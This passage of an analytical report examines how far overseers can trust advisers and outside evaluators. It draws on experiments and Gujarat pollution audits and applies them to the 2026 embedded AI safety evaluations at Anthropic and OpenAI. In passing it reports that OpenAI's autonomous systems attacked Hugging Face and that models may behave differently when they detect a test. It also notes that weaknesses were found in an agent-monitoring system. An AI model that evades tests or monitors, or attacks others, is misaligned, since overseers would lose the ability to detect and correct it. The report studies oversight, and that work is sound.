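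These low rates don't mean that the players were good at resolving disagreements. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they nearly always took an AI's answer instead. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the player, the player rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, players who had the correct one abandoned it more than 10% of the time. Agreement between AIs strongly persuaded the players, which is risky when models tend to make the same mistakes.

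When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was close to useless for telling who was right. Players were drawn to explanations that quoted the question or resembled its wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. As players gained practice over the tournament, their success at picking the correct AI when the AIs disagreed rose from 27% to 75%.

The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers targeted AI weaknesses. Current models would probably make fewer errors for the players to catch. Quiz players also learn the correct answer soon after they choose, so they can find out which AI to trust much faster than most overseers.

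### Seeing through a biased adviser

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested advice from people with something to gain. Eighty business students played either an expert or a client. One of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing, and only the expert knew which. Instead of choosing a project, the client could take a sure amount, drawn at random between $0 and $10, in which case the expert earned nothing.

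The researchers varied the expert's rewards and whether the client knew them. In the last row of the table, B was worth only $5 to the client even when it was the better project. A false claim means recommending the worse project.

| Situation | Expert's reward for A / B | False claims for A | False claims for B | Client accepts A | Client accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | $8 / $8 | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
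| Known bias | $10 / $5 | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden rewards, biased expert | $10 / $5 | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Hidden rewards, unbiased expert | $8 / $8 | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Client prefers A | $8 / $8 | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

The unbiased experts behaved much as Morris's model of reputation predicts. When clients suspected a bias towards A, these experts often recommended B even though A was better, because clients were more likely to accept that recommendation. In the last row, the experts gave clients the advice that the clients wanted to hear.

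Clients were too suspicious of experts with a known bias. These experts recommended A honestly often enough that clients should have accepted it 68% of the time, but they did so only 45% of the time. When experts' rewards were hidden, clients were slightly too trusting, accepting B 72% of the time when they should have done so 66% of the time. This is weak evidence that people overlook the distorted advice of unbiased experts, because the difference is small and the experiment had only four separate sessions. Overall, clients earned about $27, compared with the $20 they would have earned by ignoring the experts and the $30 they would have earned by responding perfectly to them.

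The experts lied between 41% and 62% of the time when lying paid, but they would have lied every time if they had cared only about money. Other cheap-talk experiments have also found that senders tell the truth, and receivers believe them, more than theory predicts, a pattern Cai and Wang called overcommunication in 2006. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, receivers believed more than predicted mainly when rewards were hidden.

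An overseer can't rely on any particular adviser to be this honest. Of the 40 experts, 7 lied at least 80% of the time when they gained by lying, and 8 lied less than 20% of the time. She also can't infer much about an AI from people's reluctance to lie.

### Would safety reviewers behave the same way?

None of these experiments involved people who review AI systems for safety. The prediction most likely to carry over to safety reviewers is that they investigate less when an adviser sounds sure, since both fact-checkers and professional recruiters reduced their effort. The models' assumption that reviewers account for evidence they share with the adviser looks doubtful. Radiologists failed to do this in their own field, and a safety reviewer who reads a developer's test report may not know which of her other sources rest on the same tests.

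Experiments have largely not tested rare hazards. About two thirds of the statements the fact-checkers judged were true, so they saw many true and many false ones. A reviewer who meets one hazard in a hundred proposals might search less and would have few chances to learn from her mistakes. Unlike a strategic adviser, the AIs in these experiments also didn't adjust their advice to how people checked it.

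In a more direct test, researchers would give professional reviewers past cases with known outcomes, most of them safe, and randomly vary whether the reviewers see the developer's assessment before or after investigating for themselves. The researchers would need to record which checks the reviewers ran as well as what they decided. Some of the assessments should come from people or AIs who benefit from approval and know how the reviewers will check.

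## How reliable is outside expert review of frontier AI safety?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside specialists work inside their companies to assess the safety of "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems. These specialists correspond to the advisers in the earlier models, because they can investigate and report but can't stop a training run or block a release.

The overseer may be the company's own management, which can change how it trains a model or cancel a release. It may also be a board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, or a government, whose powers depend on its laws. Members of the public also read the published reports, but they can only put pressure on the people who decide. In each case, the company currently chooses which experts to admit.

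Earlier outside testing gave the public less information. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of its models before release. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, did some of the early evaluations. But according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's work should not be considered an audit of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

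### The 2026 arrangements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR was the first to get this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture.

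OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, Transluce investigates how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The terms of these partnerships appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and quotations collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares three of the arrangements.

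| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
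| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected safety tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities for examining it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

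Payment from AI companies plays a smaller part in these reviews than client fees do in most audits. METR relies on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but uses large amounts of free AI access that the companies provide. METR says its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

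Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI that METR lacks.

More auditors should follow, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Anthropic acknowledged in September that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply.

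### The critics and the case for secrecy

Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

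Reviewers with fuller access also face criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had disclosed those ties itself.

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information confidential because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). These reasons are legitimate in some cases, but a company could also use any of them as a respectable excuse to hide or delay bad news.

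### What METR could and couldn't publish about Anthropic

METR tested these terms in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. A company whose AI speeds up AI development has less time to notice and correct safety problems.

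METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it. An outside scientist might have read it differently but can't check, so the public has to defer to METR for much of this assessment.

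On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August claims. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report more bluntly, finding that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

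These reviews show that an evaluator with privileged access will publicly contradict the developer that granted it, but not how often the evaluator is right. To measure that, researchers would need many assessments and a reliable record of which systems turned out to be dangerous.

### When auditors stopped working for the companies they audited

Nobody has run an experiment that varies how AI evaluators are chosen or paid. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

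Industrial plants in Gujarat had to submit regular audits to the state's pollution regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things together:

- The regulator's side, not the plant, assigned the auditor, at random.
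- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors reported values just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Firms that audited plants in both groups were more honest under the new rules, so the change in incentives mattered, not just who did the audits.

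The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The audits therefore improved the plants' conduct as well as the regulator's information.

The reforms might work best together. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation loses a client worth 10, and technicians recheck one report in five. The penalty for a false report would have to exceed 50 to make honesty worthwhile. But if the regulator assigns and pays the auditor, reporting a violation no longer means losing a client, so even a small penalty is enough unless the plant offers a bribe. The experiment introduced the main changes at the same time, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

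The conflict of interest carries over to AI most directly. An AI company that picks its own evaluators has the same incentive to prefer lenient ones, and outside funding and repeat tests could weaken that incentive in the same way.

The effects in Gujarat may not be the same size in frontier AI review. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two technicians with the right equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. It also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random. Few organisations can assess a frontier AI system, and each has its own speciality. If two of them disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer, the second assessment doesn't prove that the first was wrong.

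Gujarat's auditors were often dishonest before the reforms, whereas METR's published criticism gives no sign of dishonesty. The reforms cut false reports by 80% in Gujarat, but similar reforms might change much less where reviewers are already honest.

### Who selects and pays the evaluator

In theory, a company's choice of evaluator depends on what happens if nobody produces evidence. Suppose a rigorous evaluator catches 90% of hazardous models, a lenient one catches 50%, and neither flags a safe model. With the losses from the running example, the overseer blocks when the chance of a hazard is above 9.1%.

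| Share of models that are hazardous | Evaluator | Chance of hazard after a pass | Overseer's decision after a pass | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | – | – | 5 |
| 5% | Lenient | 2.6% | Approve | 2.5 |
| 5% | Rigorous | 0.5% | Approve | 0.5 |
| 30% | None | – | – | 7 |
| 30% | Lenient | 17.6% | Block | 7 |
| 30% | Rigorous | 4.1% | Approve | 3 |

When 5% of models are hazardous, the overseer approves by default. A company that wants every release approved would then prefer no evaluator, or a lenient one if it must have one. When 30% are hazardous, she blocks by default and only a pass from a rigorous evaluator will change her mind, so the company has a reason to hire one.

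But she has to be able to tell which kind of evaluator the company hired. If she trusted every pass, the company would switch to a lenient evaluator, since more of its models would pass. She would expect this and go back to blocking everything.

So a rule that a company may not release a model until an overseer approves it could improve the company's own choice of evaluators. Most of the 2026 arrangements work the other way round. The company can go ahead unless someone with authority stops it, which gives it less reason to look for a severe critic. (This is an inference from the model. Companies may also want rigorous criticism because they care about safety, or because they expect stricter laws.)

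Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing this evidence would let outside scientists tell which evaluators are competent and would make it harder for companies to get away with using friendly ones. She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, as METR and Transluce do. In the Gujarat example, the lost client worth 10 could instead be lost access worth 10. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its language without saying anything false, especially if it also worries about looking alarmist, as in the models of reputation.

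METR has so far kept its access despite its criticism. In March 2026 it reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in May it published its critical review. Anthropic nevertheless admitted six METR staff in October. These are a few cases involving one well-known evaluator, and a company might treat a less prominent one differently.

An independent fund could pay evaluators, and a public body could assign them and guarantee their access for a fixed period. The Gujarat results support paying and assigning evaluators this way. Guaranteed access extends the same reasoning, but no experiment has tested it.

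### How visible is the evaluator's work?

In the earlier testing model, an adviser did more work when the overseer could see its effort and would ignore a report based on too little. The embedded evaluators reveal part of their effort by publishing the number of staff, the length of the visit and their methods. Transluce has also promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

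The scope of an assessment can matter as much as the effort put into it. Suppose 30% of models have a serious problem. An evaluator looking in the right place would find it 90% of the time, but can examine only a fifth of the places it could be. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem only from 30% to 26%. If the company knows where the problem is and steers the evaluator elsewhere, a clean report doesn't lower the chance at all.

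The evaluator therefore needs some freedom to choose where to look. METR has this freedom within the OpenAI training run it will examine. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A refusal is useful information for readers if Transluce can report it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would make such differences easier to compare. It defines auditing as rigorous checking of a company's safety and security claims and practices by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

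By that description, the pilots at OpenAI belong near the lower end because they last weeks or months and the company sets much of their scope. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic goes further, but it would still have to withstand deliberate deception to reach the top level. A published level would let readers quickly tell a six-week study of selected tests from an audit of the whole company, though it wouldn't show how competent the auditors were.

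### How much of the evidence can the evaluator verify?

It is harder for a company to fake thousands of transcripts than to write a reassuring summary, so evaluators with access to a model's raw reasoning, training records and earlier versions can rely less on the company's word. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem behind the attack arose much earlier, during development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it.

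Verifiable records don't establish what a model would do in a new situation, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Cotra adds that companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to verify or disprove, so she would rather evaluators investigate open questions than certify existing claims.

Conversations with staff are harder to verify but can show reviewers where to look. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

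This resembles the models in which silence counts as bad news. A refusal should make readers suspicious, and a formal statement exposes the company to embarrassment or worse if it proves false. But if employees speak only in conversations the company has approved, the evaluator may never hear the remark it would have asked OpenAI to confirm.

Outside reviewers are still vulnerable to deliberate deception by developers. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report. It acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer who tried to game the review. Better access since then has made deception harder, but nobody has measured by how much. A company could test this directly by planting a known problem without telling the evaluators and recording whether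 they found it.

### Can the company withhold what they find?

When a company sometimes has a good reason to redact evidence, a redaction is weaker evidence of bad news. Suppose safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company must hide some of them for commercial reasons, regardless of their value, but can choose whether to hide the rest. The earlier formula for an adviser who may have no evidence implies that the company will hide any other score below 24 if it must hide 10% of its scores, and any other score below 49 if it must hide 90%.

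If commercial secrets are very common, the company can hide almost all of its below-average results without arousing much suspicion. A narrow rule about what counts as a secret would therefore make the remaining redactions more informative, as well as protecting individual facts from redaction.

The 2026 terms are better for readers than this model suggests, because the evaluator sees the hidden evidence and can publish a conclusion. METR told readers when an important finding depended on redacted material. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. That rule is hard to enforce if a passage is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

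Companies had similar control over the evidence in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR also wrote each company a private report, so the people who could fix a problem learned more than the public did.

Transluce is under a stricter limit and can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before a model is released. Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so a body with some authority will know about them even if the public doesn't.

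Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. The two approaches are compatible but have different risks. Broad publication may help competitors or attackers, while confidential auditing leaves the public dependent on a few experts who may share the same blind spots.

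A second evaluator with access to the redacted evidence could reduce that dependence, and it should reach its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. The redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic was ambiguous, so even an honest disagreement between two teams would show readers how much the conclusions depended on judgment.

### Can anyone act on a warning?

A report, even an accurate one, has no value for a decision that it can't change. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, so it could use Transluce's findings directly. The committee will also hear disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's managers don't resolve. A member of the public who learns that the same model is dangerous can't delay its release. Under the Accord, an auditor's warning will matter only if the company responds or a government has some other power to make it respond.

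Warnings also have to arrive in time. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. If a danger were equally likely to cause harm at any point in the six months after a release, a warning after four months could prevent at most a third of the expected harm. When publishing a warning would help attackers, it can be worthwhile to delay publication for repairs, but the deciding body should get the warning at once.

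An outside review can lead a company to correct its own report. When METR published its critical review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report. Fixing weaknesses in a safety system takes more work than correcting a report. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and had found several. Such a finding reduces the risk only if the company fixes the weaknesses, and the evaluators cannot make it do so.

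In Gujarat, plants had a reason to respond because the regulator could punish them, but even there more information wasn't always enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports a related experiment in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found far fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves, and officials reserved their heaviest penalties for extreme violations. An AI regulator that receives many reports may have the same problem if it lacks both the staff to pick out the most serious findings and the power to act on them.
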